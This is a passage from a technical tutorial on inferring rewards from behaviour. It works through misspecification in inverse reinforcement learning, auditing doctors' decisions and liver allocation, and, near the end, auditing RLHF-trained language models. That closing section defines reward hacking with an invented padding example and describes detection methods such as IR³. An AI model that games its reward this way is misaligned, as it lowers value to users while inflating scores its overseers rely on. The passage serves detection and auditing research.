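Most analysts choose a behavioural model instead of learning one, so the error from a wrong choice matters more in practice. Suppose the cautious doctor, with weights of (-0.3, -0.7), believes that side effects are half their true size. Only the next visit counts. When the true side effects are $z$, the doctor subtracts $0.7 \times z/2 = 0.35z$ and acts like someone with weights of (-0.3, -0.35) and accurate beliefs. The analyst, who assumes accurate beliefs, rescales these weights and reports (-0.46, -0.54).

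The doctor now appears to weigh tumour reduction and side effects almost equally. Suppose treatment would bring a patient 0.30 less tumour and 0.20 more side effects. The doctor expects only 0.10 more side effects and treats, because the weighted benefit of 0.09 exceeds the expected weighted harm of 0.07. By the doctor's own values this is a mistake, because the true weighted harm is 0.14. The fitted weights match the records perfectly and would also match more records of the same kind. But if a colleague shows the doctor the correct figures, the doctor will stop treating such patients, while the fitted weights will still predict treatment.

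The size of the error depends on how wrong the belief is:

| Side effects the doctor expects | Acts like | Reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| True size | (-0.3, -0.70) | (-0.30, -0.70) |
| 90% of true size | (-0.3, -0.63) | (-0.32, -0.68) |
| Half of true size | (-0.3, -0.35) | (-0.46, -0.54) |
| A quarter of true size | (-0.3, -0.175) | (-0.63, -0.37) |

A small misjudgement barely changes the result, but a large one makes a cautious doctor look aggressive. If the doctor is Boltzmann-rational with a sharpness of 10, the false belief also makes the doctor look less consistent. When the doctor believes side effects are half their true size, the product of the sharpness and the weights changes from (-3, -7) to (-3, -3.5), so the analyst would report a sharpness of 6.5 instead of 10.

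### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which wrong assumptions each standard model can tolerate. Assuming unlimited data, they ask whether the learned reward still leads to the right optimal policies or, more strictly, ranks all policies correctly.

The optimality model tolerates no error in their sense. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models pass the strict test if the only error is in the noise level, because a wrong sharpness only rescales the reward. This assumes that the analyst lets the size of the weights vary. Suppose the aggressive doctor, with weights of (-0.7, -0.3), has a sharpness of 10, but the analyst assumes 5 and forces the sizes of the weights to add up to 1. Patients like A then imply weights of (-0.9, -0.1), and for patients like B even (-1, 0) isn't extreme enough. The analyst would wrongly conclude that side effects hardly matter to the doctor.

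The Boltzmann model passes the weaker test under a much wider range of errors. It recovers the right optimal policies whenever the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But the right decisions for the patients on record don't guarantee the right weights. Recall the doctor who maximises reward but makes mistakes on 18.5% of patients, whatever the stakes. If this doctor has the aggressive weights, patients like A and patients like B both receive treatment 81.5% of the time. The log-odds are 1.48 for each, so

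$$0.30\,|w_u| - 0.30\,|w_z| = 0.30\,|w_u| - 0.10\,|w_z| = 1.48,$$

which gives $|w_z| = 0$. The fitted reward correctly recommends treating both, but an auditor who read the weights would conclude that the doctor ignores side effects altogether. For a new patient with 0.30 less tumour and 0.90 more side effects from treatment, the fitted reward recommends treatment, and the real doctor would usually refuse.

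No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected that small errors of this kind would still produce similar policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, tests this with a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave the learned reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be.

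Their explanation uses potential shaping, which can be shown with an example. Suppose a doctor can operate now for a reward of 0.7, or give a drug first for a reward of 0 and operate at the next visit for a reward of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, giving the drug first is worth 0.9, so the doctor chooses it. If the rewards for the drug and the later operation become -9 and 11, the total is still $-9 + 0.9 \times 11 = 0.9$, so an analyst who assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ can't distinguish the two reward functions. At $\gamma = 0.8$, giving the drug first is worth 0.8 under the original rewards and is still the better choice, but it is worth -0.2 under the altered ones, so operating now is better. With a larger change to the rewards, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.899 is enough to reverse the choice.

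A similar problem arises when the effects of actions change. Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which someone who tries to move right may slip diagonally up or down. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for every move to the right, including diagonal ones, and another gives -1 for a straight move and 2 for a diagonal one. If all three moves are equally likely, both rewards average 1 point per attempt, so behaviour on this grid can't distinguish them. Without slipping, every attempt to move right produces a straight move, which earns 1 point under the first reward and -1 under the second.

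Even with the right discount factor and effects, a small change in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward. A very weak preference for treatment and a very weak preference against it both produce a doctor who treats about half of all patients, although the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because adding a large shaping term can make the rewards bigger without changing the behaviour.

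These are worst cases, and they use rewards that an auditor who fits two outcome weights would never consider. Skalse and Abate say themselves that restricting the rewards might remove some of their counterexamples, although the true reward then has to be among those that remain. Patient A shows the difference. When the next two visits count, leaving A untreated implies that the ratio of the tumour weight to the side-effect weight is below

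$$\frac{0.30 + 0.10\gamma}{0.30 + 0.80\gamma}.$$

This limit is 0.38 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.40 at $\gamma = 0.8$, so a modest error in the discount factor hardly matters here. It rises to 1 at $\gamma = 0$, so assuming that the expert ignores the future is a more serious mistake. Requiring a readable reward rules out absurd ones, but an auditor who is badly wrong about the expert can still infer the wrong reward.

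### The more hopeful evidence

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, like doses, they can always construct an expert who is very close to the assumed model but leads the analyst to infer a badly wrong reward. This expert has an unusually strong preference for the exact doses in the record, but not for other doses nearby. They consider such an expert unlikely in practice.

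Their positive result applies when both the assumed policy and the true one are *strongly log-concave* in the reward's parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The average squared error in the parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average distance between the true and assumed policies}),$$

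where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities. Improving the model of the expert therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also show that this distance is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the expert's beliefs about what actions lead to.

The limits can be too loose to use. With two actions, rewards between -1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula allows a distance of up to 20, while a doctor who treats 77% of patients and a model that predicts 50% are only 0.15 apart. The result also requires strong log-concavity, which excludes even the simplest two-weight example. If only the next visit counts, the probability of treating patient A depends on the difference between the sizes of the two weights, so raising both equally leaves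 it unchanged. Strong log-concavity doesn't allow that for any patient. Hong and colleagues expect that a weaker condition would be enough, and averaging over varied patients might provide one.

Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and that they measure error by the distance between parameters. Weights of (-0.01, -0.01) and (0.01, 0.01) are very close by that measure, although they represent opposite preferences.

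The experiments are more reassuring. In three small grid worlds, simulated agents either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, agents misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to play. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the agent. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this human policy.

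But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so an error in one outcome's weight could not be offset by an error in another's. The assumed model of the human players also improved by mixing in more and more of the correct answer. A real analyst might correct one bias and leave another in place, which could make the result worse. For example, if a doctor underestimates both tumour volume and side effects by half, the doctor's choices still reflect the true ratio of weights, so an analyst who corrects for only one of these beliefs will introduce an error.

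The usual assumptions can still be too inaccurate, even if the growth is gradual. In randomly generated decision problems and a driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that assumed the correct type of bias with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves.

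## Checking a fitted model and auditing human decisions

No test can prove that an auditor has assumed the right behavioural model, but several can show that something is wrong. The antibiotics study by Bica and colleagues is a good case for these tests because they applied CIRL to real doctors. Temperature and white blood cell count had the largest weights in the model fitted to 6,631 patients, and the fitted policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions, against 77.5% for the next best method.

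### Recovering known weights

In the first check, the auditor simulates a doctor with chosen weights, fits the model to the simulated records and sees whether it recovers those weights. The auditor should repeat this with several quite different doctors, because a single result might look plausible even if the method isn't responding to the doctor's weights. For example, the fit might return about (-0.45, -0.55) both for a doctor with weights of (-0.7, -0.3) and for one with weights of (-0.3, -0.7). The method also fails the check if its estimates are right on average but vary so much between runs that a single run is unreliable.

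CIRL passed a test like this on a simulated doctor with two outcomes. That doesn't show that it works on intensive-care records, which have more outcomes, many of them correlated. An auditor can build a closer test from the records by starting with real patients' histories, using an outcome model to generate what follows, and letting simulated doctors choose the treatments. This outcome model should differ from the one used in the fit. Otherwise the fit uses a perfect model of treatment effects, which no real auditor has.

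At least one simulated doctor should follow a fixed rule instead of weighing outcomes, such as starting antibiotics whenever a patient's temperature passes 38.5 degrees and continuing them for five days. The method will still return weights for this doctor. If the real doctors' weights look similar, the auditor has no grounds for saying that the real doctors weigh outcomes against each other.

### Predicting decisions that the fit has not used

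Next, the auditor sets some patients aside before fitting, then uses the fitted policy to predict what their doctors did. The auditor should set aside whole patients rather than single decisions, because decisions from the same stay resemble each other. The fitted policy should predict better than a rule that always picks the most common action and a rule that always repeats the previous action. The auditor should also train a plain classifier, which predicts actions from the same histories without using a reward. If the classifier does much better, the doctors are responding to something that the reward can't express.

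Bica and colleagues compared CIRL only with other IRL methods. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on a similar task, predicting antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 patients from the same database, using seven measurements at up to six time steps. Its main score is the probability that a model ranks a random decision to treat above a random decision not to treat, so guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.57, while neural networks that used the patient's history scored 0.83 and 0.84. The paper's own readable method, in which a network uses the history to produce a small logistic regression for each patient at each step, scored up to 0.82. An auditor who used only logistic regression as the plain classifier would therefore have had a very weak baseline.

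Their results also suggest that a trivial rule, always predicting antibiotics, would be right about 72% of the time. The logistic regression had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened) of 0.20. Always forecasting the overall rate of prescribing, $p$, would score $p(1-p)$, which is 0.20 when $p$ is about 0.72 or 0.28, and their other scores rule out 0.28. Since logistic regression hardly beat guessing, the true rate is probably close to 0.72.

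The two studies used different patients, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the doctors in the CIRL study prescribed at a similar rate, the weakest method there, at 70.1%, did no better than the trivial rule, and CIRL beat that rule by about 11 points. Repeating the previous action might do better still. Deuschel and colleagues found that the decision rules they recovered differed mainly because of earlier prescriptions, since patients already on antibiotics tended to stay on them. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics as a course lasting several days, and a reward for lower temperature can reproduce that pattern only indirectly.

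Even a policy that beats every rival may have the wrong weights. In a hypothetical ward, 85 of 100 patients are clear cases, for whom any sensible weights recommend the same action. A model that reverses the doctor's priorities would still match at least 85% of the doctor's decisions, slightly more than CIRL did. But it could be wrong about all 15 contested cases, in which rival sets of weights recommend different actions. Auditors should therefore report accuracy on contested cases separately.

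### Changing the assumptions

The auditor then refits the model with other discount factors and another behavioural model, such as Boltzmann-rational choice with a default action. The published antibiotics weights come only from a discount factor of 0.99, which hardly discounts anything within a short stay. Doctors might consider the whole stay or mainly the next day's temperature, so it would be reasonable to also try 0.5 and a value in between.

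If the weights change order or sign between versions of the model while the share of matched actions barely changes, the records don't show which version is right. The auditor should then keep only the claims that hold in all of them. For example, if temperature ranked first at every discount factor but white-cell count fell from second to fifth at 0.5, the auditor could report the result for temperature and drop the one for white cells. Agreement between versions is reassuring, but they could all share a mistake, such as assuming that doctors know how well antibiotics work.

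### Putting intervals on the weights

Bica and colleagues report 83.4% accuracy for CIRL with a margin of 0.17 percentage points, but they give only a single set of values for the antibiotics weights. They did repeat the fit ten times in their simulation. Repeated training on the same records shows how much the results vary with the random parts of training, but not how much they depend on which patients happened to come to the hospital.

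Resampling measures how much each weight depends on which patients are in the record. The auditor draws 6,631 patients from the record at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then refits everything, including the outcome model, and repeats both steps a few hundred times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval for each weight.

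Patients A and B from the first section show how wide such an interval can be. Take the Boltzmann-rational doctor who treats 77 of 100 patients like A and 86 of 100 like B. The size of the side-effect weight (times the sharpness) was 3, the difference in log-odds divided by 0.20. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{0.20}\sqrt{\frac{1}{100\times0.77\times0.23}+\frac{1}{100\times0.86\times0.14}} \approx 1.9,$$

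so the 95% interval runs from about -0.6 to 6.7. With 200 decisions, the auditor can't even be sure that the doctor wants to avoid side effects. With 1,000 patients of each kind, the interval narrows to between 1.9 and 4.2.

For CIRL, resampling with 200 full runs could take 400 million training steps. Formal statistical theory may provide intervals with less computation for some models, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) is recent work in that direction. Neither kind of interval covers errors in the assumptions, so the refits in the previous check are still needed alongside them.

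### Testing the outcome model on its own

Bica and colleagues tuned their outcome model by how well it forecast what happened to patients it had not trained on. This is a sensible first test, but it covers only the actions doctors took, and the reward also depends on forecasts for the actions they rejected.

Fever is a difficult case because very high temperatures tend to fall by the next day anyway, and a feverish patient who gets antibiotics may also get paracetamol. If the model has no record of the paracetamol, it may attribute the whole fall to the antibiotics. It could then forecast treated patients' temperatures very accurately even though its estimate of the antibiotics' effect was wrong. To explain the prescriptions, the fitted reward could place a large weight on lowering temperature, even if antibiotics barely change a patient's temperature within a day.

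An auditor can look for such errors by comparing the predicted effect with the results of a randomised trial, where one exists for similar patients, or by examining an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. For example, the study by Deuschel and colleagues included haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, among its seven measurements, and there is no obvious reason why a dose of antibiotics would change it by the next day. If the model predicts a clear change, it is probably picking up differences between the patients who did and didn't receive the drug.

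### What the doctor saw and the record lacks

A model can pass all of these checks and still describe the doctors unfairly, because they may have known something that nobody recorded. Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information it would take to make the recorded decisions look optimal.

In one example, doctors choose between two drugs. One suits patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and the other suits everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the record omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would infer that the second drug is better and that the doctors choose wrongly for a quarter of their patients.

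Their method has two stages. It first fits an ordinary maximum-entropy reward to whatever is on record. It then freezes that reward and gives each patient a personal adjustment:

$$R_n(x,a) = \bar R(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the shared reward, $x$ is the recorded measurements and $n$ labels the patient. Each $\mu_k$ is a point in the space of measurements, and $\kappa$ is 1 at that point and falls towards zero with distance from it. The number $z_{n,k,a}$ makes action $a$ more or less attractive for patient $n$ near $\mu_k$. A penalty keeps these numbers small, and the measure of missing information is the sum of their absolute values, averaged over patients.

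We can calculate the size of the adjustments in the two-drug example. The researchers set the sharpness of choice at $1/0.3$. Because doctors give the second drug three times as often, the shared reward favours it by $0.3 \times \log 3 = 0.33$. Giving each doctor's actual choice a probability of 90% takes a reward advantage of $0.3 \times \log 9 = 0.66$. Patients who got the second drug therefore need an adjustment of 0.33, and those who got the first need 0.99, because their adjustment must also cancel the shared preference. The average is about 0.49. If blood pressure were recorded, the shared reward could explain the choices and the adjustments could shrink almost to zero.

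The second stage has to keep the shared reward frozen, or it could change the explanation for everyone instead of measuring what the first stage left unexplained. Fixing the shape of $\kappa$ also matters, because if the method could multiply the adjustments by a large number inside the reward, it could make them look arbitrarily small.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and 1,684 real intensive-care stays involving low blood pressure. The table shows the share of actions matched before and after the adjustments. For navigation, the share covers only the places where the hidden information matters.

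| Task and information available to the method | Matched before | Matched after | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices with the same hidden cause | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices with separate hidden causes | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
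| Chemotherapy, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The measure works as intended in the simulations. Two choices with one hidden cause need about as much adjustment as a single choice, while two separate causes need about twice as much. In the chemotherapy simulator, the adjustments also concentrate in the months when ordinary IRL predicts treatment badly, so an auditor could use them to choose which decisions to ask doctors about. In intensive care, withholding the useful measurements more than doubles the adjustment, and restoring the weak predictors hardly reduces it.

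The remaining 5.63 is harder to interpret. The authors assume that the doctors are close to optimal. If they are, the figure reflects information that the record lacks, such as what a doctor noticed at the bedside. But doctors who saw exactly what is on record and made random mistakes would also need adjustments, and the reported experiments don't measure how large those would be. An auditor could measure them by simulating such doctors, with enough mistakes to lower the ordinary match to 63%. If the simulated doctors also needed an average adjustment of about 5.6, the real figure would not be evidence of missing information.

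The 89.4% match isn't evidence either, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own treatment. In intensive care, the method has 30 locations and four actions, so it can adjust up to 120 numbers to fit a stay with about 60 decisions. A good match is therefore unsurprising, even though the penalty holds most of those numbers near zero.

Auditors have another reason for caution because a personal adjustment is mathematically a different reward for a different patient, whatever the reason for the difference. If doctors withheld a drug from some patients out of prejudice, and the record didn't identify those patients, the method would produce the same kind of adjustment as it would for a sound clinical reason. The authors say the measure doesn't recover the missing information, so someone has to look at the files or ask.

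In the antibiotics case, the obvious omissions from the seven measurements that Deuschel and colleagues used are laboratory cultures, chest X-rays and how ill the patient looked. A positive culture is one of the strongest reasons to prescribe antibiotics. If the inputs leave out culture results, the model will attribute some of their influence to fever and white-cell count.

### Agreement with guidelines

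Bica and colleagues note that their antibiotics weights match guidelines on infection, and that doctors often stop antibiotics once temperature and white-cell count return to normal. This makes the weights plausible. If potassium had been weighted most heavily, that would have been a good reason to look for a fault.

But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the reward had seven outcomes, as many as Deuschel and colleagues used. A random ranking would put temperature and white-cell count in the top two places one time in 21. A fast heart rate is another standard sign of serious infection, so any two of the three would have looked like confirmation, and a random ranking would put two of them on top one time in seven. The authors also explained the ranking after seeing it, and a prediction made beforehand would have been more convincing.

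Guidelines also tell doctors when to suspect an infection, not which outcomes to want. The reward puts a weight on the patient's temperature after treatment, but a doctor who prescribes because a fever suggests sepsis mainly wants the patient to survive and might not care about the temperature itself. Wanting to change the temperature and wanting the patient to survive both lead to prescriptions for feverish patients, so both motives agree with the guidelines.

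The choice of patients also limits the result. Everyone in the study received antibiotics at some point during the stay. If a doctor decided every day not to prescribe for a mildly feverish patient, that patient isn't in the data. We can therefore learn something from the weights about when doctors start and stop antibiotics for patients who get them, but much less about who gets them.

Bica and colleagues present their method as a way to find variation between institutions, but their study didn't compare any. Its data come from a single hospital in Boston, and the fitted model has one set of weights for all the doctors. The study shows that the method can produce a plausible description of real prescribing, but it falls short of an audit.

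### Comparing an institution with itself

An audit usually needs a comparison, because a weight of 0.4 on temperature means little unless we know the weight elsewhere or in the past. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) studied how the allocation of donated livers in the United States changed between 1995 and 2020. The expert here is the whole allocation system, including its rules.

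When a donor liver arrives, someone must choose a recipient from the waiting list. The choice has little effect on which organs arrive later, so the researchers treat each decision separately and don't need a discount factor, which causes problems in other settings. They score each possible match by a weighted sum of eight features, such as the patient's age and blood tests, and assume that better matches are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. The weights can change from one decision to the next, with small changes more probable than large ones. The researchers then look for a sequence of weights that makes the actual choices probable.

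The analysis covered 2,500 organ arrivals and compared each recipient with two other patients drawn from the waiting list. In 2000, INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was the least important of the eight features. It became much more important over the following years, as did creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Both lost some importance towards the end of the decade and regained it after 2015.

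These changes fit the history of the rules. In 2002 the allocation system adopted MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that depends heavily on INR and creatinine. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions for patients whose condition the score didn't reflect, and in 2015 the authorities capped those exceptions. The method had no information about these dates. A false pattern would be unlikely to change at the right times, so this result has much better support than the antibiotics weights.

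The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers report importance as each feature's share of the total, and the shares add up to 100% even if the eight features together hardly affect the choice. According to their appendix, waiting time was the dominant factor before MELD, but it isn't one of the eight, so the figures for 2000 only show how the remaining influence was divided. INR probably did become more important, since its weight also became more positive over time, but the size of the increase may be unreliable. The researchers also removed everyone who never received a transplant, so the rejected candidates apparently don't include patients who died waiting, whom an auditor concerned with fairness would want to look at first.

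Hüyük and colleagues warn that an auditor should fix the hypothesis and the dates beforehand, and not "fish for and explain any trends found". Their own explanation of bilirubin comes close to doing that. Bilirubin is also part of the MELD score, but its importance didn't rise until 2008. They suggest that its smaller role in the score hid the effect until patients became sicker. That might be right, but one can find a reason for almost any date after the fact. They rightly treat the delay as something to investigate.

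In their simulations, a single fit to 500 decisions by an agent whose weights never changed had an average error of 0.252. Dividing the decisions into ten periods and fitting each separately raised the error to 0.424, not much better than assuming that all features matter equally (0.477). An auditor who fits separate weights for ten doctors with 50 decisions each may likewise find large differences between doctors who weigh the features identically. The drifting model reduces this problem by sharing information between neighbouring periods. An auditor can do the same for doctors by assuming that their weights are similar unless the records clearly show otherwise.

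### Separating preferences from everything else

Two hospitals can treat different shares of their patients even when their doctors decide in the same way, because their patients differ. Suppose doctors at hospitals X and Y treat 80% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, but 80% of cases at X are severe, compared with 40% at Y. Then X treats $0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 70\%$ of its patients and Y treats $0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 50\%$. To remove this effect, the auditor applies both fitted policies to the same set of patients and compares the recommendations. This works only for kinds of patient that both hospitals see.

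Differences in knowledge are harder to remove. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) contrasts two clinicians who override a computer's recommendation of the same diabetes drug. A newly qualified nurse practitioner refuses because the drug is unfamiliar, and an experienced doctor refuses because the patient's potassium is too high. It would be wrong to read both refusals as a dislike of the drug. The paper also explains that a clinician paid for each service may refer a patient to a cardiologist, while one whose contract rewards keeping overall costs down may not refer the same patient.

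An auditor can collect evidence on each of these explanations:

| Possible difference | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Patients | Apply both policies to the same patients, and check for information that only one hospital records |
| Beliefs | Ask doctors to forecast the outcomes of each option, then see whether they still disagree when given the same forecast |
| Resources | Compare decisions on days when beds, staff or drugs are short with decisions on other days |
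| Rules and payment | Read the protocols and contracts, and compare decisions before and after they change |
| Preferences | Present both groups with the same written cases, forecasts and resources |

The last comparison is the closest an auditor can get to measuring preferences alone, although doctors may answer a written case more carefully than they treat a patient on a night shift. The auditor can then check the hospital records to see whether the same difference appears in practice.

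An auditor who tests 50 identical doctors with 95% intervals should expect two or three to look unusual by chance. Before naming anyone, the auditor should check whether the same doctors stand out in a later set of records.

Published work of this kind often has a purpose other than auditing. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) cites earlier uses of IRL to model how clinicians treat sepsis and manage ventilators, but it aims to learn objectives for treatment policies. An auditor has to account more carefully for patients, beliefs and rules than a policy designer does, because the designer can test whether the resulting treatments look sensible, while the auditor has to defend a statement about particular people.

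### Wording a finding

Suppose the fitted ratio of tumour weight to side-effect weight stays between 1.2 and 2.5 at hospital X and between 0.4 and 0.9 at hospital Y, across resamples and every discount factor tried. This is far from enough evidence to conclude that doctors at Y care too little about tumours. The doctors acted as if they had these weights, but that doesn't establish their motives. Their choices also depended on what they believed, and the records can't show what the right ratio is.

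The evidence could support a finding like this: "For patients with similar recorded measurements, doctors at X treated more often than doctors at Y between 2022 and 2024. This is consistent with doctors at X giving more weight to tumour size than to side effects, and doctors at Y doing the reverse. We have not established whether the doctors have different priorities, expect different side effects or follow different rules." The report should also state how well the model predicted the contested cases and how many patients the comparison covers.

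Before publishing this wording, the auditor should show it to doctors at both hospitals, along with a few of the cases that contributed most to the difference. If Y had too few nurses to monitor treated patients, its doctors will probably say so quickly, and the auditor can then check the staffing records.

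## Auditing language models through their inferred rewards

Developers train some language models to maximise a reward, whereas nobody trained the doctors at hospitals X and Y to maximise a weighted sum of outcomes. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which response they will prefer. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An auditor who treats such a language model as the expert therefore knows that a reward helped to shape its behaviour.

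The optimality assumption is therefore more plausible here than for a doctor, but it can still fail. Developers stop training when the budget runs out or progress slows, which is usually before the optimum. The model may also learn something other than what the developer rewarded. If every training question was simple, a model that always answers briefly would earn the same reward as one that is brief only on simple questions, and the two would differ only on harder questions. Even if a reward shaped the model, the model may not compute anything like that reward when it responds.

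### From two models to a reward

Let the prompt be the history $h$ and the whole response a single action $a$. Let $\pi_0$ be the baseline, the model before RLHF. Developers usually penalise the trained model for moving too far from the baseline, so that it keeps writing normal text. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\Big[R(h,a) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_0(a\mid h)}\Big],$$

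where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a\mid h) = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid h)\,e^{R(h,a)/\alpha}}{Z(h)},$$

with $Z(h)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\alpha\log Z(h) - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The reward is then

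$$R(h,a) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_0(a\mid h)} + \alpha\log Z(h).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so if training reached the optimum, an auditor can recover the reward from the two models' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. Jarrett and colleagues applied the same rule to doctors who depart from a default, which here is the baseline model. Potential shaping adds no further ambiguity, because the whole response counts as one decision.

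In this invented example, a user asks a factual question and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Response | Baseline probability | Reward | Probability at the optimum | Scaled log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 60% | 1.0 | 42.0% | -0.18 |
| Same answer with padding | 30% | 1.5 | 57.1% | 0.32 |
| Refusal | 10% | 0 | 0.9% | -1.18 |

The log-ratios differ from the rewards by the same amount in every row, so the auditor correctly finds that padding adds 0.5 and that a short answer is worth 1.0 more than a refusal.

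Suppose the developer stops early, when the three probabilities are 50%, 45% and 5%. The scaled log-ratios are -0.09, 0.20 and -0.35. Padding then seems to add 0.29, and a short answer only 0.26 over a refusal. The order is still right, but the auditor would conclude that the developer rewarded padding slightly more than answering at all, when the actual reward for padding was half as large.

The formula returns a reward even when neither model was trained from the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) infers the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The two were built separately, so the training this reward describes is purely hypothetical. The paper also points out that log-ratios can exaggerate changes in rare tokens (words or word fragments that a model seldom produces). A token whose probability rises from one in a billion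 to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiply each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first figure almost to zero and the second to 0.48.

A recovered reward also does not prove that a developer used reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, implies a reward for each token. To claim that a developer optimised a model for a reward, an auditor needs evidence from the training history.

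### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as optimisation that raises the reward model's score while lowering the true preference, which nobody observes directly.

Suppose users dislike padding, and so would value the three responses above at 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Training to the optimum raises the average score from 1.05 to 1.28 but lowers the average value to users from 0.75 to 0.71.

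An auditor who recovers the reward perfectly will find that padding earns an extra 0.5, but to recognize this as a fault, the auditor also needs separate information about what users want.

### How IR³ looks for exploited features

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines a recovered reward with examples of known faults. The method needs only responses from the trained model and the baseline, so an auditor doesn't need the original reward model or the training logs.

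The first step is to train a separate neural network to recognise the trained model's responses. For each prompt, the network sees one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, in random order, and gives each a score $r$. The probability it assigns to response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

If the trained model is optimal, the best possible scores are the rewards divided by $\alpha$, plus a constant for each prompt. We can check this with a pair from the example. If one response is padded and the other is short, the chance that the padded one came from the trained model is proportional to $0.571 \times 0.6$, and the chance that the short one did is proportional to $0.420 \times 0.3$. The odds are 2.7 to 1, which is $e^{0.5/0.5}$, as the formula predicts. $Z(h)$ cancels, so the method never has to add up over all possible responses. An auditor who doesn't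 know $\alpha$ can compare the sizes of rewards with each other but can't recover their original scale. (The paper's own version of the log-ratio formula leaves out $\alpha$.)

An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could skip the network and calculate the log-ratio directly. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that these rewards depend heavily on exact wording. The paper compared log-ratio rewards with rewards from an extra output layer, both trained on the same preferences. The log-ratio rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but about as accurate or more so when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

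One of their experiments also shows that an inferred reward may be a poor guide to what a model will do. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The log-ratio reward ranked a valid route above an invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a valid route. A log-ratio measures how much training changed a response's probability, and a response that has become a thousand times more likely can still be very rare.

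The second step of IR³ makes the network's score readable. The score is a weighted sum of a long list of internal numbers, none of which has a name. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as repeating the question. Since the score is linear in the internal numbers, it is approximately linear in the features too:

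$$\hat R(h,a) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(h,a) + c.$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $\omega_i$ is its fixed weight. This is the usual weighted sum, except that an algorithm chose the features and a person still has to name them.

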